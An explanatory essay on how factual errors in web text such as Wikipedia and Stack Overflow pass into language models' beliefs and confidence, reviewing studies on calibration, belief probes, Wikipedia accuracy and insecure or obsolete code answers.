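# How errors in human-written web text become language-model beliefs and stated confidence

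## How a model learns from text, and what it means for it to believe something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that might come next. A simple procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the program again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The model's knowledge comes from training on trillions of words, a large share of which people wrote and put on the web, such as encyclopedia articles, forum answers, product reviews and code. Most of that text is right about most things, but some of it is wrong and usually isn't labeled as wrong.

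### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token to a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" carries information from "New" and "Orleans". From the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely one.

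Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this exercise over a huge body of text. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what follows. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token the writer really used would get a slightly higher probability next time. The quantity that training drives down is the loss:

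$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true.

Suppose a hundred web pages contain a sentence about what cracking your knuckles leads to. Seventy end it with "arthritis" and thirty, correctly, with "nothing". If the model gives "arthritis" probability $q$ and "nothing" the rest, its average loss on that word is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$, which is smallest, at about 0.61, when $q = 0.7$. A model that put 99% on "nothing" would be closer to the truth but would have a loss of about 3.2, so training would push it back towards the majority answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer that is likely in the training text an imitative falsehood.

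Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining in statistical terms: the model approximates the distribution of its training text, which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". (They also prove that some errors would appear even if the text were flawless, which is a separate problem.)

A text predictor may track truth to some extent, even though it is trained to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a system achieves its training aim from the aim alone. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. Similarly, knowing where New Orleans is helps a model predict many pages. But where many pages are wrong in the same way, predicting the text conflicts with tracking the truth, and those are the cases that matter here.

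### Post-training

A freshly pretrained model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) publish a complete recipe for one family of open models in *Olmo 3*. The model first imitates example conversations, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then practises on tasks that reward good results, many of which a program can check. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 45 billion of post-training, less than one percent as many. Post-training also seems to leave stored facts mostly where they were. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transplanted internal states from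 a model reading a true statement into the same model reading a false one, and recorded which transplants shifted its verdict towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these effects before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The models are small and the statements very simple, but the result suggests that learning to hold a conversation does not by itself remove an error absorbed in pretraining.

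### Four kinds of error in human text

If someone copying a cake recipe types 530 degrees instead of 350, that is a random error. Another careless copyist will type something else, so the wrong versions do not agree with one another. The belief that knuckle cracking causes arthritis is a shared error, because thousands of people hold it independently of any one page and write down the same wrong thing.

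Outdated errors are statements that were true when written but no longer are. For example, a page that names a football club's manager becomes wrong when the club dismisses him. Training sets contain many such pages because developers work from stored copies. The Wikipedia text used to train Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, dates from March 2023. Deliberate errors occur when someone writes something they know is false, such as a hotel owner who posts glowing guest reviews under invented names.

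The categories of error overlap. A typo becomes a shared error once a hundred sites have copied it, and a hoax does so once people believe it. Pages can also agree on a false statement because it was once correct or because somebody repeated it on purpose. For a system that learns by prediction, the cause of an error matters less than how many pages agree on it and what kind of pages they are.

### Measuring what a model believes

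People disagree about whether a program can believe anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models are trained on token prediction from start to finish, so any beliefs they had would be about correlations between tokens. Tracing errors requires only a weaker, operational definition of belief, which implies nothing about inner experience. In this sense, a model believes an answer if it consistently favors that answer across different wordings and tasks.

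Researchers can test whether a model believes something by asking it many times in different ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments) and gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They fitted a single hidden number per case, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and checked whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were less coherent and often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt framed the same choice as a bet.

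A model's consistent answers to one set of prompts can still mislead a tester about what it believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on artificial documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the correct inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, so a tester who gave it only those problems would have concluded that it firmly believed the law. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

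Another approach compares probabilities directly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, pair each question $x$ with a true answer $y^+$ and a plausible false one $y^-$, and compute

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

For the atomic number of gold, the pair is 79 and 78. A positive difference counts as belief in the true answer, and a negative one as belief in the false answer. The size of the difference measures the strength of the preference, which a single printed answer does not show. But the comparison covers only two candidates, and the model may give a third a higher probability than either. A long correct name is also at a disadvantage against a short wrong one, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and no term is positive.

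A probe is a small separate classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, rather than its output. Researchers collect activations $h$ while the model processes statements they have labelled true or false, then fit a direction $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, a score between 0 and 1, is high for the true ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. Internal measures can also detect knowledge that does not appear in a model's answers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), an internal scoring method detected more factual knowledge than any output-based method in all three models tested, with an average relative gap of 40%.

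It is hard to know what a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one well-known set of probes fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes on layers 4 to 10 sorted plain statements about cities almost perfectly but got the negated versions backwards, while probes on the middle layers handled both. The early layers seem to register whether the sentence contains a "not" rather than whether it is true. But wording does not explain all of the probes' results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes with a classifier that saw only the words. On statements about Spanish–English translation, probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97, while the words-only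 classifier scored 0.49, about chance.

A worse ambiguity for inherited errors is whether a probe detects what is true or what most people believe. Researchers have to build probes from settled facts, and on settled facts the two are nearly the same, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. A probe that detected popular belief would pass every test on settled facts and then mark a common misconception as true.

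Agreement between measures is therefore better evidence of belief than a high score on one. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) got a model to use a false fact in its work, which looks like belief. But the model often dropped the claim when challenged, and its activations did not resemble those for facts it had really learned.

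### Three forms of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model may give the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. This is its answer probability, which the user normally doesn't see. The model may also write that it is 95% sure, which is a numerical stated confidence, or write "I think it's Canberra", where "I think" is an epistemic marker, a phrase that signals certainty or doubt. Nothing in next-token prediction forces these three to match. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also counts abstention, such as "I don't know", as an expression of uncertainty.

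Answer probability, which looks like the most objective of these measures, depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the penalty on long answers. The answers' average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether answer probability or stated confidence was better calibrated, so a claim that one is more trustworthy means little without the exact prompt.

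Epistemic markers such as "I think" are tied even more loosely to a model's confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a given model uses each marker consistently, even if it doesn't use it as humans do. They estimated the model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the results for each marker. The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. For GPT-5, the typical error in estimating confidence from a marker rose from 0.11 within a set to 0.26 across sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

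### Calibration

A model's confidence is useful to a reader if it matches the model's accuracy, a match called calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence.

Real answers come at many confidence levels, so researchers sort them into bins, measure the gap in each bin and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This is the expected calibration error (ECE). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write it as

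$$ECE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m \left| acc_m - conf_m \right|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, and $acc_m$ and $conf_m$ the accuracy and mean confidence there. The ten answers above fill one bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. If we add ten more answers at 50% confidence and eight are right, that bin is also off by 30 points, this time because confidence is too low, and the ECE stays at 0.30. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. In this example it is zero, because mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, even though each bin is off by 30 points.

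A model can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero. A model can also be right on exactly 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, while the other 10% are mostly popular misconceptions.

Showing that a model has inherited a confident error from its training text takes evidence of three things. First, the text must contain the error, which only a check of the pages can establish. Second, the model must prefer the wrong version, and must have learned it from the text rather than produced it through some other failure. Third, the model must give the wrong answer with more certainty than its record on such questions supports.

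## How accurate Wikipedia is

Most language models train on Wikipedia, and developers generally treat it as some of the best text they have. People have been measuring its accuracy for twenty years, with very different results. A group of pharmacologists found that its drug articles matched their textbooks 99.7% of the time, while a veteran Wikipedia editor found errors in 90% of the top-tier articles he checked. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of statements and the second is a share of articles. The researchers also defined errors differently.

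### Statements that contradict each other

One way to find errors in Wikipedia without an outside authority is to look for statements in it that contradict each other. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 atomic facts at random from a November 1, 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. An atomic fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense alone, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936".

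Nobody can compare 700 facts with millions of articles by hand, so the team built CLAIRE, a language model connected to a search engine that covers Wikipedia's passages, tables and infoboxes (the summary boxes beside an article's text). For each fact, CLAIRE searches for related material, checks the results for a conflict, and uses what it has found to choose the next search. It can also look up whether two mentions of a name refer to the same person, or generate an explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, from 0 to 1. The claim about Costa comes from the article on his fellow architect Oscar Niemeyer, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 27, 1902, which would make him 34.

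CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 of those by hand, or 3.3% of the sample. At 99% confidence the sampling error is 1.7 points either way, which gives a range of 1.6% to 5.0%, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reviewed the work for The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for each other. The "at least" in the headline is a little strong, because 80 million is the middle of the range and sampling error alone could put the true number at half that.

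The figure is "at least" because the hand check removed CLAIRE's false alarms, but nobody searched for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed, and it probably missed some. On a separate set of facts with known answers, it scored the contradicted fact higher than the consistent one in about 75% of random pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Newer models also do poorly at this kind of work. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied mistakes that newspapers had to correct, planted similar ones in test passages and asked models to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 52%. F1 falls both when a model overlooks wrong words and when it marks correct ones, so the score doesn't show which problem was worse. It seems safest to treat a count of errors that an AI found and people confirmed as a minimum.

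To see what kinds of contradiction occur, Semnani and colleagues built a second collection, WikiCollide, of 955 facts, 331 of which conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. They drew the facts from 50,000 articles that editors have marked as especially important and used a model to discard those with no apparent conflict, so the proportions may differ from those in Wikipedia as a whole. Of the contradictions, 54.7% involve numbers, and in 23.0% the two figures are only one unit apart. Logical conflicts make up 17.5%, differing definitions 10.6%, dates and sequences of events 7.9%, and confusion over the person, place or organization 6.0%.

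Some of these contradictions are mild. One article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, and another to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. A third gives "28th or 27th century BC", so historians may not know which is right. The labelers did try to leave out harmless differences. For example, they did not count a disagreement over whether the 5-cent subway fare of 1904 equals $2 or $1.70 in 2023 money, because the $2 could be rounded.

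The team also published rates by subject. History has the highest at 17.7%, followed by everyday life at 16.9% and society and social sciences at 14.3%. Technology is at 9.4%, and mathematics is lowest at 5.6%. All ten subjects are above the overall 3.3%, which can't happen if the overall figure is their average. Part of the explanation is that the appendix chart counts "potentially inconsistent" claims, meaning those CLAIRE flagged before anyone checked them. But CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the random sample, and nine of the ten subjects exceed that too. If each fact belongs to one subject, the rates could average 6.3% only if more than four fifths of the sample were mathematics. The subject rates probably rest on a different sample or a different way of counting. In the main sample, 21 of the 44 flags were rejected when checked by hand, so I would expect at most the ranking to survive a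 proper check, with history worse than mathematics. Even that ranking could partly reflect how often historical figures share a name.

### Why a contradiction rate is not an error rate

The share of Wikipedia statements that contradict another statement can be higher or lower than the share that are false. Suppose eleven articles give the year of a battle, and one of them has it wrong. All eleven statements count as inconsistent, because each contradicts at least one other, but only one is false. If all eleven articles give the same wrong year, every statement is false but none counts as inconsistent.

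The 3.3% could be higher than the share of false facts, because some of the 23 confirmed facts were presumably true but contradicted by a false statement. It could also be much lower, because a false statement that appears only once, or that every article repeats, contradicts nothing. Repeated mistakes are the more worrying kind for what models learn. These are the shared errors described in the previous section, and a search for contradictions can't find them unless at least one article has the correct version.

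### Errors in featured articles

Comparing articles with outside sources avoids this problem. Bayer's *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* describes a month of such comparisons in October and November 2025. Wikipedia's front page presents a featured article every day, one of the 0.1% that have passed the editors' strictest review. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits since 2003, gave GPT-5 a link to each day's article and asked it to find at least one error. He checked every alleged error himself and agreed with at least one in 28 of the 31 articles.

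GPT-5 reported 56 errors. Bayer confirmed 38 of them (68%), rejected 13, left four undecided and set one aside because it depended on how one reads the article. Several of the false alarms seem to have occurred because the software that fetched the page dropped pieces of text, and GPT-5 reported gaps that no reader would see. In another case, GPT-5 relied on an ancient historian whose work is online to reject a date that the article had taken from a modern book. This suggests that GPT-5 would also miss errors that can be found only by checking a printed source. The prompt asked for "at least one" error, and GPT-5 usually stopped after one or two, so 38 is not a full count of the errors in those articles.

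The confirmed errors vary widely in seriousness. One article equated five miles with ten kilometers. Another said a snooker player needed "four snookers" to stay in a match, apparently because a copy editor had misread the word "foul". Bayer considered most of the errors serious and a few nitpicky, but he was the only judge, and other editors disputed some of his verdicts in the comments. For example, he counted a statement that two British coins "could not co-exist" as false because both circulated for about ten years, but an editor who had checked the source replied that it was a figure of speech. If that article were not counted as having an error, the result would be 27 of 31, or 87%. Editors also objected that the front page favors variety and recently promoted articles, so a month of it is not a random sample of the site's 6,821 featured articles. That objection is fair, but if the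 rate across all featured articles were low, a month at 90% would still be very unlikely.

Some of the errors had lasted for years, including two that had lasted almost 13 and almost 16 years. In another case, the infobox for 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave the building 70 floors, while the article's opening correctly called it a 67-story tower. Bayer traced the wrong number to an apparent act of vandalism in 2020. It had stayed there for five years, even through the article's day on Wikipedia's front page. Olmo 3 trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, which would include the wrong number if it kept the infoboxes.

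Mistakes can also stay on Wikipedia after they have been corrected elsewhere. Bayer summarizes work by Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), who traced 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers. They classed 71.6% of the citations as problematic, mostly because the Wikipedia article didn't indicate that the paper had been retracted. These problems lasted a median of 3.68 years.

### Comparisons with textbooks and with Britannica

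The most favorable figure for Wikipedia's accuracy comes from medicine. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) randomly chose 100 drugs from a list that medical students in Munich have to learn. They collected statements from two German textbooks about each drug's uses, mechanism, side effects, contraindications and processing by the body, and kept only those that appeared in both books. The German Wikipedia contained 83.8% of these statements, and what it contained was 99.7% accurate. For the English Wikipedia, which they tested on 50 drugs, accuracy was similar and completeness was 93.1%.

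These are excellent results for a narrow part of the encyclopedia. Any statement on which two textbooks agree is well established, and an editor can look it up. The researchers checked only those statements, so an error elsewhere in the articles, such as in a drug's history or patents, would not have affected the 99.7% figure.

Accuracy should be judged separately from completeness. Hunter, Lee and Persaud (2018), in *A comparison of the content and primary literature support*, compared Wikipedia with Lexicomp, a paid reference for clinicians, on five common drugs. Wikipedia had some information on 42.5% of the 80 points they looked for, compared with 95.0% for Lexicomp. But when they searched the research literature for side effects that only one of the two listed, they found support for all seven of Wikipedia's and for 191 of Lexicomp's 302. Seven is too few to prove much, and Lexicomp's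 longer lists draw partly on reports outside the journals. Still, Wikipedia would be a poor source for a doctor who needs a dose, while a model trained on it would mostly miss information rather than learn something false.

The best-known comparison was published by the journal Nature in December 2005. Nature sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which was which. From the 42 usable reviews, its reporters counted factual errors, omissions and misleading statements together and found 162 in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Only eight problems were serious, four in each encyclopedia. The article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had the most problems, 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. One was calling him the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th.

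Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a retraction. It complained that one reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and that another had received passages from two articles joined by a sentence from neither. It also objected that the journal had accepted reviewers' claims without checking them and had treated editorial choices about what to include as errors. It pointed out that even by the journal's own count, Wikipedia had a third more problems. The journal refused to retract, replying that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any mistakes in the reviews should have affected both alike.

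That reply defends the comparison reasonably well, except where the reviewer saw incomplete text, but it doesn't support the absolute numbers. If reviewers were too strict with both encyclopedias, both totals are too high. The figure of "four errors per article" also includes omissions. Wikipedia has been edited for more than twenty years since then, so the figure is a weak guide to the version that models train on today.

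### From errors per fact to errors per article

Most of the apparent disagreement between these studies goes away with a short calculation. If each fact in an article has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, then an article with $n$ facts is free of errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of an encyclopedia's facts are wrong, the chance that an article with 200 facts contains at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. So 99% of an encyclopedia's facts can be correct while most of its articles still contain an error.

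| Error rate per fact | Article of 50 facts | Article of 200 facts | Article of 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Solving the formula for the error rate shows that Bayer's result, errors in 28 of 31 articles, requires only about 1.2% of facts to be wrong if each article has 200 facts, and 0.23% if each has 1,000. The larger number may be closer for featured articles, which tend to be long. The estimate by Semnani and colleagues implies about 2.4 billion facts in the English Wikipedia, or roughly 350 per article across around seven million articles. At 1,000 facts per article, Bayer's 90% is compatible with the 0.3% error rate in the drug study.

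Independence is the weak assumption here, because a careless editor or a bad source tends to spoil several facts in the same article, as with the 19 problems in the Mendeleev entry. This clustering leaves more articles without any errors, so reaching 90% would require a higher error rate per fact. Bayer's check surely missed some errors, which also pushes the estimate up. None of these studies measured the rate directly by comparing a random sample of facts with outside sources. I think the rate is between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent.

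The error rate per article matters to a person who wants to rely on a whole article. A model in training predicts text piece by piece, so the error rate per fact is a better guide to what it learns, and Wikipedia is very accurate by that measure.

### What reaches the training set

Wikipedia editors who notice a problem they can't fix attach a maintenance tag, a visible note that a passage contradicts itself, for example, or conflicts with another article. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) point out in *WikiContradict* that people who prepare Wikipedia for pretraining typically remove these tags but keep the text they mark. The model then receives the doubtful passage without the warning that readers see.

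Keeping the tags would be of limited help. In February 2024 Hou and colleagues found about 1,200 articles tagged for a contradiction, while Semnani and colleagues estimate that there are tens of millions of contradictory facts. Hou's team examined 261 tags and found only 130 valid. From those they wrote 253 questions with two conflicting answers, such as how many monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, which was three in one passage and two in another. In 36% of the questions, noticing the conflict takes some reasoning. They then asked models 48 of the questions without showing them the passages. GPT-4 gave both answers without favoring either 2% of the time, and gave only one or favored one 58% of the time.

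Wikipedia's contradictions also get into the tests researchers use to score models. FEVEROUS contains claims that annotators labeled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of its "supported" claims conflict with another part of Wikipedia, so an annotator reading a different article could have labeled them "refuted". One claim concerns a French nobleman, born in 1492, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Wikipedia's table for the dukedom dates the title to 1492, and Bayer found the error still uncorrected in late 2025. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have a single answer, 4.0% of the answers conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

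A model that has learned the correct version of such a fact can lose a point for it. A model can also gain a point for a mistake if it learned the mistake from the same Wikipedia article that was used for the answer key, and this case is harder to notice.

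## How accurate Stack Overflow is

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, usually with a few lines of code that a reader can copy. The site opened in 2008 and holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, so it is an obvious source of training text for models that write code. Researchers have reported fault rates from under 2% to 45%. Most of these figures give the share of posts with at least one fault of a particular kind, so they are more like the share of Wikipedia articles that contain an error than the share of facts that are wrong.

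### What votes, acceptance and reputation certify

The person who asked a question can accept one answer, which is then marked with a check. Other users can vote answers up or down, and both kinds of vote affect an answer's score. Authors earn reputation points from upvotes. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the rate as 10 points for each upvote on an answer. Users with at least 20,000 points count as "trusted" and can edit or delete other people's posts.

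The asker alone decides which answer to accept. They presumably didn't know the answer when they asked, but they can check whether the code fixes their problem. An upvote means that somebody found the answer helpful or thought it looked right, though they may not have run the code.

A Stack Overflow user's reputation mostly measures how much they have written. Women on the site have about half the average reputation of men, but Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in the quality of their answers in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*. They attribute the gap mainly to the number of questions and answers each group posts. They also cite earlier research which found that users were more likely to upvote posts by authors with high reputations, regardless of the posts' quality. If so, a post's high score partly reflects the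 votes its author had already received.

### Misused programming interfaces

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands for using other people's code, and the commands often have to be called in a certain order or under certain conditions. Zhang (2019), in *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance*, gives two examples of answers that break such rules. Both explain how to write data to a file with a Java component called FileChannel, and both were upvoted and accepted by the asker. One never closes the channel. That does little harm in a small program, because the operating system cleans up when the program ends, but a long-running program can reach its limit on open files. The other answer closes the channel but doesn't handle errors that occur during writing.

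Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, looked for such faults in Stack Overflow posts. Their tool, ExampleCheck, learns how programmers normally use a command from about 380,000 Java projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. For FileChannel's write command, it found 2,230 examples, of which 1,829 caught errors and 1,267 closed the channel afterwards. The team repeated this for 100 Java commands and kept the 180 usage patterns that online documentation confirmed. They then compared these patterns with 217,818 Stack Overflow posts that used those commands and found possible misuse in 31% of the posts.

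In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers then read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 of them, or 72%, could harm a program that reused the code unchanged. If those 400 are typical of the flagged posts, about 22% of all the posts have a real problem of this kind. Some of these problems are omissions that an experienced programmer would expect, since people often leave error handling out of an example to keep it short, but a program that copies the example will lack the error handling too.

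The tool can also miss faults, especially those most programmers make. Java programs should close a component called PrintWriter inside a "finally" block, which runs even after an error. In a test of the tool, Zhang found that only 17% of the GitHub code that closes a PrintWriter does so in a "finally" block, so the tool doesn't easily find the correct practice by searching for the usual one.

### Insecure code

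When an app opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. If the check fails, the connection fails. A popular answer on Stack Overflow avoids this failure by making the app accept every certificate. The connection then works, but an attacker who intercepts it can pose as the server.

Fischer and colleagues measured how often Stack Overflow answers about Java security contain insecure code. They found 23,224 posts whose code seemed to use a security library. Because these were too many to read, they kept only code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form. They checked each piece by hand against a list of known weaknesses, such as accepting all certificates, using a fixed encryption key or relying on the broken hash function MD5. After they removed irrelevant posts, 644 of the remaining 1,429 answers (45%) contained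 insecure code.

The 45% applies only to recurring Java security code, not to all answers on the site. The researchers chose that code partly because people view it more often than the rest. The rate varied widely by topic. Of 505 answers about encrypted connections, 355 (70%) were insecure, compared with only 6% of answers about asymmetric encryption, which uses a public and a private key. Part of that difference comes from the checklist, which has more criteria that an answer about connections can fail.

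Insecure code also had more copies than secure code, averaging 3.8 similar snippets per group against 3.0. The largest insecure group contained 32 versions of the code that accepts every certificate. One of those answers warned against using it in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning. The researchers found no sign that anyone was spreading bad code on purpose. One Android expert with 17,700 reputation points had posted nine insecure snippets and seemed not to know about the weakness.

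### What happens when researchers repeat a study

Stack Overflow changes as users edit old answers and add new ones. One C++ snippet from January 2013 contained three weaknesses, all still there in December 2018, but users had fixed two of them by July 2020. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, use this example to explain why they repeated six security studies on newer copies of the site. Four of the six gave significantly different results.

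The most alarming change was in the results from DICOS, a tool that Hong and colleagues built to find insecure C, C++ and Android code. It compares the first and latest versions of an answer and classifies the answer as insecure if at least two of three things changed: security-sensitive commands, control flow, and security-related words in the surrounding text. This relies on the assumption that such edits were made to fix a vulnerability. On data from December 2020, Hong's team reported that 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of other answers were insecure. On data from June 2022, Jallow and Bugiel got 7.72% and 6.61%.

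When two researchers read a selection of the newly flagged posts, they found only 11% insecure, compared with 91% in the original study, so the new flags don't show that insecure answers became four times as common in eighteen months. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the drop to changes in the site's code. But when they ran the published program on the same version of the dataset that Hong's team had used, it flagged 26,550 posts, whereas Hong's team had reported 12,458 insecure posts. Jallow and Bugiel asked for an explanation and received no reply.

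With that corrected starting point, the rate may have fallen rather than risen. Hong's team examined 668,520 posts that had at least two versions. If the rerun covered about the same number, its 26,550 flags give a rate of 4.0%. The newer data had 30,343 flags among 1,046,052 posts, or 2.9%. The published percentages of 7.72% and 6.61% also can't both be right if the overall rate is 2.9% and all three use the same set of posts.

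The measured rate of weaknesses in Stack Overflow's C and C++ snippets depends partly on the software used to measure it. One study found weaknesses in 11,748 of 646,716 snippets (1.8%). When Jallow and Bugiel repeated it on a newer dataset, they found weaknesses in 30,254 of 388,749 (7.8%). They deliberately used a newer version of the checking program, as a research team working in later years would have done. They also had to replace the software that identified C and C++ snippets, because the original was no longer available. The newer dataset therefore accounts for only part of the increase, and the two percentages alone don't show how large that part is.

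For Python, by contrast, the share of accepted answers containing insecure code fell from 9.8% of 7,444 in the original study to 2.2% of 10,139 in the repeat. This comparison is more reliable because Jallow and Bugiel first reproduced the original numbers on the old data. Even so, the number of snippets open to code injection, the most common weakness, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. Either the insecure code is now concentrated in far fewer answers, or the way it was counted changed.

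Old security mistakes on Stack Overflow rarely get fixed. Jallow and Bugiel traced 2,370 Java snippets that other researchers had labeled in 2016, of which 687 were insecure. By September 2023, users had fixed nine of the insecure ones. People who notice problems usually point them out in comments under the answer. More than 3.1 million posts have a comment about security, but only 98,139 of them (about 3%) also have an edit that the editor described as security-related. A training set that keeps answers but drops comments would lose most of these warnings, much as it loses Wikipedia's maintenance tags.

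### Outdated answers

Some answers become wrong because the software changes. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports 52,177 answers with a comment that used a word such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". A manual check suggested that about three quarters of these answers were obsolete.

In 58.4% of these cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the researchers conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably obsolete when posted. For example, somebody recommended a component called SoapFormatter to a C# programmer, and another user pointed out three minutes later that it was obsolete. But the 58.4% applies only to answers that drew such a comment. People following the question are likely to read a new answer, while one that goes out of date five years later may have no reader who bothers to complain.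 The share of all outdated answers that were obsolete from the start is therefore probably lower.

Few authors respond to these comments. Users had updated 20.5% of the 669 answers that the researchers confirmed as obsolete, and had added a new answer instead in 6.3% of cases. These responses took 118 days on average. Of the obsolete answers, 63.8% would still work with older software, so they are wrong only for readers with newer versions. These answers often don't specify a version.

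Nobody knows how many answers are out of date. Comments had identified only 0.36% of answers as obsolete under the tag with the highest rate, the programming environment node.js, and that figure is a minimum because comments miss some obsolete answers. Outdated references are much more common among answers that mention internet standards. Documents called RFCs define these standards, and an official list records which ones a later document has replaced. Of 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, about half (10,793) cite one that is no longer current, and users had updated 611 of those. These answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a new standard often keeps most of the old rules.

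### Correct answers and best answers

All of these studies look for particular faults, so they don't show whether a typical answer is correct. Comparisons with the accepted answer may not show this either. Amendola and colleagues had language models choose the best answer to each question, and the models picked the one the asker had accepted between 47% and 68% of the time.

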